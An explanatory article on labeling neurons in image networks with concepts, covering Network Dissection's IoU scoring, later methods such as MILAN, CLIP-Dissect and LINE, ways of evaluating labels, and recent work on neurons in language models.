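# Network Dissection and the labeling of neurons with concepts from their top-activating inputs

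## What a neuron's concept label is and how Network Dissection assigns one

Network Dissection labels individual neurons in an image-recognition network with words. It runs a large set of annotated pictures through a trained network, records where in each picture a neuron is most active, and gives the neuron the word whose annotated regions best match that activity, such as "lamp", "dog" or "chequered". Bau, Zhou and colleagues proposed the method in *Network Dissection* (2017) as a measure of how closely a network's internal representations match concepts that people have names for. Later methods replace the fixed word list with generated descriptions or an open vocabulary.

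A neuron (the 2017 work calls it a unit) is one component of a network that outputs a single number. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, repeat the same computation at every position in the picture, so each neuron produces a grid of numbers, called its activation map, that is much coarser than the picture. High values mark where the picture contains whatever the neuron responds to. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron will respond to, because training only adjusts the weights to improve the answers of the network as a whole. One neuron in AlexNet, an early and much-studied convolutional network, responds to table lamps, although researchers trained that copy of the network only to name kinds of places.

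In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and treat as present or absent in an image or a pixel. A label is the word or phrase that a method assigns to a neuron. Researchers used to find labels by collecting the image patches that activated a neuron most strongly, called its exemplar set, and looking for what the patches had in common. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of the method, describes this process for a scene-recognition network. Three people independently wrote a short phrase for each neuron after seeing its top patches, and the most common phrase became the neuron's description. This takes a lot of human work for a network with thousands of neurons, and it produces no score for comparing networks.

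### The annotated images

Network Dissection needs a probe dataset (the images that researchers run through the network to label its neurons) and a concept set (the possible labels). Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) serves as both. Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing datasets and adding color names automatically.

| Category | Where the annotations come from | Average images per concept | Number of concepts |
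|---|---|---|---|
| object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |
| part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| color | automatic procedure | 59,250 | 11 |

Zhou and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts. The rows add up to 1,376, possibly because some words occur in more than one category. Most annotations mark a region pixel by pixel, while scene and texture words apply to a whole image. The merging reduced every annotation to a plain English word, dropped positions such as "left" and "top", and kept only words with at least ten images. A pixel can carry several words, so a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

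### From activation map to label

The procedure needs no training. It runs every Broden image through the network and then, for each neuron $k$, finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so a neuron with generally large outputs gains no advantage.

Because the activation map is coarser than the annotations, the next step enlarges it to the size of the annotation mask, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. Every pixel whose enlarged value reaches the threshold belongs to the neuron's region $M_k$. The method compares this region with the region $L_c$ that the annotations give to concept $c$, adding up over all the images before dividing:

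$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. It equals 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Both areas are summed only over images that have annotations in the concept's category. Otherwise, firing on wood in images where annotators never marked materials would lower a material detector's score.

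A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, its label is the one with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues count the different concepts among a layer's labels and call the result the number of unique detectors. They report that raising or lowering the cut-off changes how many neurons qualify but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

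Suppose the images hold 1,000,000 pixels in all, and a neuron marks 0.5% of them, or 5,000. "Lamp" covers 20,000 pixels, and 3,000 of the neuron's pixels fall on lamps. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 22,000, or 0.136. Even if all 5,000 marked pixels fell on lamps, the IoU would be only 5,000 / 20,000, or 0.25. This is partly why the score looks low for a neuron with 60% of its marked pixels on lamps.

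The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. An overlap of about 960 pixels is enough to reach it, so a neuron can get the label "lamp" even if four-fifths of the pixels it marks are outside lamps. The cut-off is still well above chance, since a neuron that marked pixels at random would hit about 100 lamp pixels and score 0.004.

The ceiling in this example holds generally. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that a concept covers, and suppose that all images carry annotations in its category, so that the neuron marks a share of 0.005. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller region and the union no smaller than the larger one, which gives

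$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(0.005,\ p)}{\max(0.005,\ p)}$$

Only a concept that covers exactly 0.5% of the pixels can reach a score of 1. A concept that covers 12.5% can score at most 0.04. Concepts that cover more than that, or less than 0.02%, can never become labels, however closely a neuron's activations match them. If only some images are annotated for the concept's category, the neuron may mark more or less than 0.5% of the pixels counted in the score, and the maximum score changes accordingly.

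Colors are the clearest case, because every pixel in Broden has a color name. Eleven colors share all the pixels, so the average color covers about 9% of them, and a perfect detector that marks only 0.5% of pixels would score 0.055. Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.25% and 4% and found that looser thresholds gave more neurons generic labels such as colors and textures. For example, a neuron that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both labeled "brown". This is partly because marking 4% of the pixels raises the best possible score for the average color from 0.055 to 0.44. They chose the tight threshold to identify what activates a neuron most strongly. "Horse" is therefore a fair label for the second neuron's top 0.5% of activity, though "brown" may better describe the rest.

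### Checking the labels and comparing networks

Bau and colleagues tested whether people would accept the labels. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk fifteen images per neuron, with the most activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scenes. At conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters found 71% of the Network Dissection labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the phrases that people had written. At conv1, the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has too few words for the simple colors and patterns that conv1 neurons respond to.

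These percentages cover only the neurons for which raters had accepted a human description, 194 of the 256 at conv5, so they do not give the share of all neurons with a good label. Acceptance also varied widely by type of concept. In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels for texture neurons at conv5, compared with 96% of the human ones. For scene neurons, they accepted 86% of the automatic labels and 81% of the human ones. Some disagreements are about emphasis rather than fact. For one neuron, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk". Raters saw only the patches that activated each neuron most strongly, so the check could not catch cases elsewhere in which a neuron responded without its labeled concept or failed to respond when the concept was present.

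In 2017, the method's main purpose was to compare networks. Within AlexNet, colors and textures dominate the early layers, and objects and parts become common at conv5. Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this order partly reflects layer size, because a larger layer has more chances to cover different concepts. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons, VGG ranked first.

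Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted by object, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen or a street depends on recognizing the many things in it. Networks trained without human annotations, for instance by solving image puzzles, developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colorize gray pictures had almost no color detectors, as expected for a network that never receives color as input. These differences are good evidence that the labels reflect something about what a network has learned, even if many individual labels are imprecise.

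The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and the 0.04 cut-off is given without justification. Only a small fraction of ResNet's neurons pass it. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts are matched to any neuron, while up to 37 ResNet neurons share the label "airplane".

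The complaint about the top scores is much weaker given that the best possible score for a concept covering 1% of the pixels is 0.5. The complaint about the cut-off stands, as the lamp example shows. The share of neurons with a label must be higher than the ratio Zhou and colleagues plot, because that ratio divides the number of different labels by the number of neurons, and 37 airplane neurons add only one label to the count. The complaint that only a quarter of the concepts are matched by a neuron is harder to answer, though classifying scenes doesn't obviously require a separate neuron for each of 1,197 words.

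A neuron without a label may still respond to something specific. Bau and colleagues say that the method works only as well as its dataset, so a neuron that matches a concept absent from Broden will score badly. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name. Their example of a concept too specific for the list is a wooden stool leg, whose detector would get a low score for "chair". The method also misses concepts that are spread over a group of neurons.

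### Is the single neuron the right thing to label?

At any position in an image, the 256 neurons of AlexNet's conv5 layer produce 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Any other direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of neurons. Earlier work had found random sums of this kind just as interpretable as single neurons. If that were right, a label would describe the layer as a whole, and there would be no more reason to assign it to a neuron than to countless other directions.

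To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256-dimensional conv5 output of the AlexNet trained on Places205, then ran Network Dissection on the rotated axes as if they were neurons. If interpretable concepts lie in most directions, rotation should change which concepts are detected but leave their number about the same. It should reduce the number if training aligns concepts with individual neurons. The number of unique concepts detected fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops that grew as the axes turned further.

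The rotation destroys no information because the next layer can undo it exactly, so a network with rotated axes can classify images just as well as the original. To check that a network can also learn from the rotated version, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained its top layers on the scene collection Places365. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without. Ten repetitions of the full rotation, on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, again reduced the number of unique detectors in both.

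Neurons therefore match concepts better than random directions do, at least for the concepts in Broden, which is a good reason to label neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. But the experiment compared neurons only with random directions, and a carefully chosen combination of a few neurons might match a concept better still. The experiment also doesn't show whether a typical neuron has one concept or several, because the method keeps only the top label. People who judged by eye had seen no difference between neurons and random directions, possibly because the top images of a rotated axis look perfectly consistent for some concepts, such as heads, and the weaker match is visible only in the IoU over the whole dataset.

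The alignment also depends on how the network is trained. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily.

### The return to neurons in language models

The case for neurons later weakened. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, secondary models that re-express a layer's activity in terms of a large set of learned directions. The rotation experiment had not tested carefully chosen combinations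 of neurons like these.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons, this time mostly in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, meaning that an account of what the model is doing needs no more neurons than autoencoder features. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audits behind these figures are preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

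The essay also revisits vision, where almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, which beat only AlexNet in the 2017 ranking, so in both lines of work, architecture matters a good deal. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, the neuron looked like a mixture because people described it in terms of objects, and a concept set without that shape would have led them to the same mistake. The magazine also quotes skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton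 of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of top models' inner workings below 0.01%.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, added more systematic evidence in November. It reports that most neurons in the model studied have either a single function or one that far outweighs the others, though some are truly polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, for each word or word fragment they process. The biggest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times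 as many as the smallest, so even if every neuron had a clear label, there would still be a great many labels to read.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though the same neuron may still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Network Dissection's labels also describe only what activates a neuron, so the label "lamp" leaves out what the network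 does with the neuron afterwards.

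## Generating labels from a neuron's most activating images

Network Dissection's word list is hard to extend because someone has to mark every new concept in the images pixel by pixel. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the annotators with a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out that training such a model also requires annotated pixels, and that the model can outline only the concepts it was trained on.

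*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combines the existing annotations into logical formulas, such as "(lamp OR candle) AND NOT street", and uses these as labels. The score is still the IoU between the neuron's region and the region the formula picks out. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search, which extends the most promising formulas by one concept at a time, keeps the ten with the highest IoU, and stops at a maximum length. This search can miss the best formula, but *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces one that always finds it. Formulas can still contain only concepts from the annotated list, so neither method can label a neuron as responding to splashes of water if nobody marked splashes.

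### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which writes a short description of whatever activates a neuron instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. For instance, one neuron in a scene classifier responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone, which is easier to describe in a phrase than in a single word.

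MILAN represents each neuron by an exemplar set of its 15 most activating images. Each image has a mask highlighting where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. The method labels the neuron from these masked images alone and ignores its responses to all other images.

To learn how people describe exemplar sets, Hernandez and colleagues built a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, including image classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each neuron, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote one sentence summarizing what the highlighted regions in its exemplar set showed. The dataset contains about 60,000 of these descriptions, which cost eight cents each.

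Two models are trained on this dataset. A captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set $E$ with the description $d$. It turns each of the 15 images into a vector of visual features, weighted toward the highlighted region, and generates a description word by word using all 15 vectors. A language model, trained only on the text of the descriptions, estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use $d$ for an arbitrary neuron.

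The captioning model alone tends to favor vague descriptions, because they fit many exemplar sets. MILAN therefore subtracts a penalty for being common:

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the description and the exemplar set, which measures, on a log scale, how much more probable the description is given these images than in general. At that setting, the penalty discourages common words such as "the" and produces ungrammatical text, so Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2.

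Suppose the captioning model gives "similar patterns" a probability of 0.04 and "plaid and checkered patterns" a probability of 0.03. In general, the vague phrase has a probability of 0.02 and the specific one 0.0001. With natural logarithms and $\lambda = 0.2$, "similar patterns" scores −2.44 and "plaid and checkered patterns" scores −1.66, so the specific phrase ranks higher even though the captioning model gives it a slightly lower probability. The specific phrase is 200 times rarer, but its rarity makes up for a factor of only $200^{0.2}$, or about 2.9, in the captioning model's estimate. With $\lambda = 1$ it would make up for the full factor of 200.

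MILAN can't score every possible string, so it uses beam search to collect 50 descriptions to which the captioning model assigns high probability, then reranks them by the score above. It can't select a good description that the beam search missed.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test whether MILAN works on unfamiliar networks, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all but one of the annotated networks, then compared its output for the remaining network with the human descriptions. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning, with higher scores indicating closer agreement.

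| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN scores highest in every comparison, and the PMI term adds between 0.01 and 0.08 to the captioning model's score. Compositional Explanations scores poorly, partly because it has a smaller vocabulary and produces long formulas. Network Dissection does better because Hernandez and colleagues ran the version with segmentation models, which covers more concepts.

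MILAN agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other, probably because it writes what a typical annotator would write, while individual annotators have their quirks. Its descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators, and across the generalization tests it used about 1,000 different words, while people used 4,600.

A better captioning model may matter as much as the PMI term. In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) trained two later captioning systems on the same dataset and got average scores of 0.381 and 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN, though they note that margins on this measure are small.

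MILAN makes several kinds of mistakes. It labeled one neuron's brass instruments "noodle dishes". For a neuron that a person labeled "sea life", it generated the vague description "similar color patterns". It labeled a neuron that highlighted the crowd at sports events "athletes", which describes the part of the picture outside the mask. For a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

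### Using the descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues argue that such a tool should be judged by whether people can use it. They first used the descriptions to study which neurons matter for accuracy in a ResNet18 classifier. They ablated neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then measured how much accuracy fell. Ablating neurons with many adjectives or prepositions in their descriptions reduced accuracy much more than ablating random ones. Neurons whose descriptions combined very different things mattered less for accuracy, but they could be exploited to fool the network. One responded to both animals and vehicles, and pasting a military vehicle into an unrelated photo made the network classify the photo as an amphibian.

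They also tested whether blurring the faces in a training set keeps a network from learning to detect faces. They ran MILAN on 12 classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet and on their counterparts trained on the ordinary version, then searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth" and checked the matches by hand. They found 213 face neurons in the networks trained on ordinary images and 142 in those trained on blurred images, a reduction of only a third. Some of the 142 responded mainly to female faces or to Asian faces. The hand check guards against false matches, but the search would have missed face neurons in either group whose descriptions contained none of the five words.

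The most practical application of MILAN was repairing a flawed network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. The network learned to rely on the writing. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random and usually wrong name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers removed these neurons one at a time, starting with those whose removal did the least harm on ordinary validation images. Removing 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a bit less than half the gap.

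The researchers used misleading images to decide when to stop removing neurons, but someone repairing a real network might not have such images. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points. Removing neurons in the same order but without regard to their descriptions gained less than one point, so most of the gain came from using the descriptions.

### CLIP-Dissect

MILAN needs 60,000 human descriptions and may do badly on images unlike the ones people described. The method that Oikarinen and Weng propose needs no annotations and no training of its own. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a picture and a fitting text get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect takes any set of probe images and any list of words, and works as follows:

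1. It computes the CLIP similarity between every probe image and every candidate concept. This gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept.
2. It runs the same images through the network under study and averages the neuron's activation map over each image. This gives the neuron's activation vector, with one number per image.
3. It compares the activation vector with every column of the matrix. The concept with the best-matching column becomes the label.

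Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two vectors, does poorly in the last step. In a test on neurons that each stand for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it picked the correct class name for only 15.9% of them. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so for a sea lion neuron, the 49,950 images that are not of sea lions can dominate the comparison.

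Their best alternative, SoftWPMI, picked the correct name for 95.0%. It is a relative of MILAN's score. The method first converts the CLIP similarities into $p(t \mid x_i)$, the probability that CLIP would choose concept $t$ for image $x_i$ out of the whole list. One could simply multiply these probabilities over the neuron's top images, but then a single image that doesn't show the concept could sink a good label. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a weight $w_i$, the probability that it belongs in the exemplar set at all:

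$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + w_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The weight falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. If the top image doesn't show the concept at all, it adds $\log 0.002$ to the sum, which lowers the score by about 6.2 points. The hundredth image can lower it by at most 3.5. With plain multiplication, a single image could lower the score without limit. The last term, here with $\lambda = 1$, penalizes concepts that fit the top images of many neurons in the same layer.

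CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to link images to words, so the probe dataset and the concept set can be chosen independently. Broden's concepts are tied to its own labeled images, whereas a user of CLIP-Dissect can add a concept by editing a text file. The default list is the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP-Dissect labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection.

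CLIP-Dissect averages a neuron's activation map, which discards where in the image the neuron fired. It gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that responds to blue. It failed completely on a neuron for white backgrounds.

### Labels with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct label for most neurons, but each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for one class, so its correct label is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng used these neurons to compare CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They restricted the test to the 267 of the 365 neurons whose class names occur in Broden, and gave both methods Broden's images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 43.82%, even though only Network Dissection had access to Broden's annotations.

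The quality of the labels depends heavily on the list of candidates. CLIP-Dissect tested this on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the sentence-embedding model mpnet to measure how similar the labels were to the true class names. The score was 0.42 with the 3,000 most common English words as candidates, 0.53 with the 20,000 most common, and 0.97 with the 1,000 true class names. Part of the jump to 0.97 occurs because a list of single words can't contain "sea lion", and a list of 1,000 class names has far fewer wrong answers than a list of 20,000 words. For hidden neurons, nobody can supply a list that is known to contain the right answers.

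Two evaluators rated CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 random hidden neurons from two networks by comparing each label with the neuron's ten most activating images. The average score was 65.5%, with "maybe" counted as half a point. The share with a clear yes is therefore lower if any answer was "maybe", though 65.5% is often quoted as the share of neurons that CLIP-Dissect describes well. Scores ranged from 41% in one middle layer to over 80% in the earliest layers.

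MILAN's advantage over Network Dissection is much less clear when their labels are tested against known classes. Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels for the final layer of the ImageNet network with the class names. MILAN scored 0.708 and Network Dissection 0.693 with CLIP's text encoder, but MILAN scored 0.279 and Network Dissection 0.295 with mpnet. Both were well behind CLIP-Dissect. In another experiment, they tried to guess an image's class from the description of the hidden neuron that contributed most to the network's prediction. CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right class for 10.3% of images, Network Dissection's for 3.4% and MILAN's for 2.3%.

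These results are compatible with the agreement scores because the two tests measure different things. Agreement with annotators measures whether a method describes the highlighted parts of 15 pictures the way people do, which is what MILAN learned to do. The final-layer test measures whether the label names the class the neuron was trained to detect. If the 15 pictures all show sea lions, "animals on rocks" might agree well with what people wrote and still be a poor label for the neuron. The final-layer test is also biased, because it covers only neurons that training has tied to a named class. A method could do well on it and badly on hidden neurons that detect edges or textures.

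### Trying out candidate labels

All the methods so far look for what a neuron's top images have in common, but these images often share features that don't affect its activation. One remedy is to generate new images of a candidate concept and see whether they activate the neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Describe-and-Dissect. It captions the top images and crops of them, uses a language model to condense the captions into a few candidate concepts, generates images of each candidate, and picks the one whose images activate the neuron best.

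The agent MAIA, also from 2024, goes further by letting a vision-language model design its own experiments. According to the prompt reproduced in *AnyBottle* (2026), which still uses it, the agent can view top images, generate new ones, edit existing ones and measure how the neuron responds. This flexibility is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a cost of about $65 to describe 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 layer and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer, including reruns for neurons that got no description the first time. At that rate, describing all 2,048 neurons of the ResNet layer would cost over $1,300.

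*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a small language model uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the top three concepts, and the label is whichever concept scored highest overall. For one neuron, the best starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). The language model proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and then "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label.

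On average, 25% of the winning labels were new concepts rather than class names from the starting list. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the labels on the benchmark from *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), which generates images of each label and estimates the probability that such an image activates the neuron more than a random natural image does. LINE scored 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect, although a software bug lowered Describe-and-Dissect's results on vision transformers.

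The benchmark suits LINE because both use the same image generator and reward high activation on its images. LINE still scored 0.93 with a different generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked how well each label predicts the neuron's activations on real images, where LINE's average correlation was about twice CLIP-Dissect's but only slightly above Describe-and-Dissect's. Taking the best concept from the starting list, without refinement, did almost as well as the full method on this check and scored 0.90 on the benchmark. LINE's advantage therefore seems to come more from testing concepts on the neuron than from the new concepts the language model generates.

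Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, look instead at images that fail to activate the neuron. They pair each of its top 30 images with the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the neuron less than average. A vision-language model sees both groups and suggests concepts present only in the first. To choose among the candidates, the method subtracts from each top image's CLIP vector $\phi^+$ the part it shares with its partner's vector $\phi^-$:

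$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\,\phi^-$$

It then adds up the results, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and picks the label whose vector is closest in direction to the sum. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared part to remove.

One example is a sparse autoencoder feature whose top images nearly all contain spiders. Other methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider", but generated images of either barely activated it. The contrastive method, whose paired images contained insects and spiders without webs, labeled it "spider web". Across four models, images generated from the contrastive method's labels produced 6% higher activation than those from CLIP-Dissect's labels, and 14% higher than those from the labels of SemanticLens, the method it extends.

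Subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the paired images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the method removed what the animals had in common and labeled the feature "elephant tree", a plant. Halving $\gamma$ restored "African elephant". In a network for detecting skin cancer, where the paired images were nearly identical, labels from full subtraction predicted the neurons' activations worse than CLIP-Dissect's labels. With half the subtraction and candidates from the contrastive prompts, the method outperformed CLIP-Dissect. It labeled one feature "longitudinal nail streaks", while several other methods had named only the type of close-up photograph.

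## Testing whether a label describes the neuron

A label can be too general, like "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, or too specific, like "black cat" for one that responds to all cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that many common checks catch only one of these errors. The paper's example is an imaginary "pets" neuron and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat.

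The table shows how four labels score for this neuron. Top-image agreement is the share of the neuron's most activating images that show the concept. Concept coverage is how often an image showing the concept strongly activates the neuron. The IoU here counts whole images instead of pixels.

| Label | Top-image agreement | Concept coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
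| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect top-image agreement, because all three images that activate the neuron show pets, which are animals. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo are evidence against "animal", but top-image agreement leaves them out because they don't activate the neuron. Concept coverage leaves out images that activate the neuron but don't show the concept, so it is perfect for "dog" even though the neuron also fires on the cat. Of the three measures, only the IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other two labels.

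Papers use "precision" and "recall" for these measures in opposite senses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs?*, treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept, so they use "precision" for the share of top-activating images that show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so they call the same quantity "recall".

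### The Monarch neuron and the bus neurons

Gale and colleagues looked for neurons whose most activating images mostly showed one concept but included only a small share of that concept's images. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 721,536 training images that it classified correctly. For one neuron in fc6, the layer after the last convolutional layer, 59 of the 60 most activating images (98%) showed Monarch butterflies. Earlier work had counted any neuron above 75% as an object detector. But those 59 images were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the set, and 72 Monarch images did not activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

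The figure of 59 is weak evidence for this, since a list of 60 images could include at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs. The 72 Monarch images that did not activate the neuron are stronger evidence. AlexNet classified all of them correctly, so it can recognize a Monarch when this neuron is inactive.

Gale and colleagues also report that, at the threshold that best separates Monarchs from everything else, about 99% of the images that activate the neuron are not Monarchs. However, Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. A neuron that fired on every Monarch and just 1% of the other images would fire on 1,241 Monarchs and about 7,200 other images, so 85% of the images that activated it would not be Monarchs. At the same threshold, the share of Monarchs that activate the real neuron is 82 percentage points higher than the share of other images that do. The neuron must therefore fire on at least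 82% of Monarchs and, because it is silent on 72 of them, on no more than about 12% of other images. It is much more likely to fire on a Monarch than on another image, though "Monarch" may not be the best name for what it responds to. Gale and colleagues suspect that it responds to some unknown feature more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

They also examined neurons that Network Dissection had labeled "bus". Their test set had 100,000 ImageNet images, including 300 from three bus classes. The table shows the neuron with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks.

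| Network and training data | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the top 100 images | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 0.15 | 45 | 131.9 | 16.1 |

A second VGG-16 neuron also had an IoU of 0.15 and 53 buses in its top 100. None of the networks' other bus neurons had more than 58.

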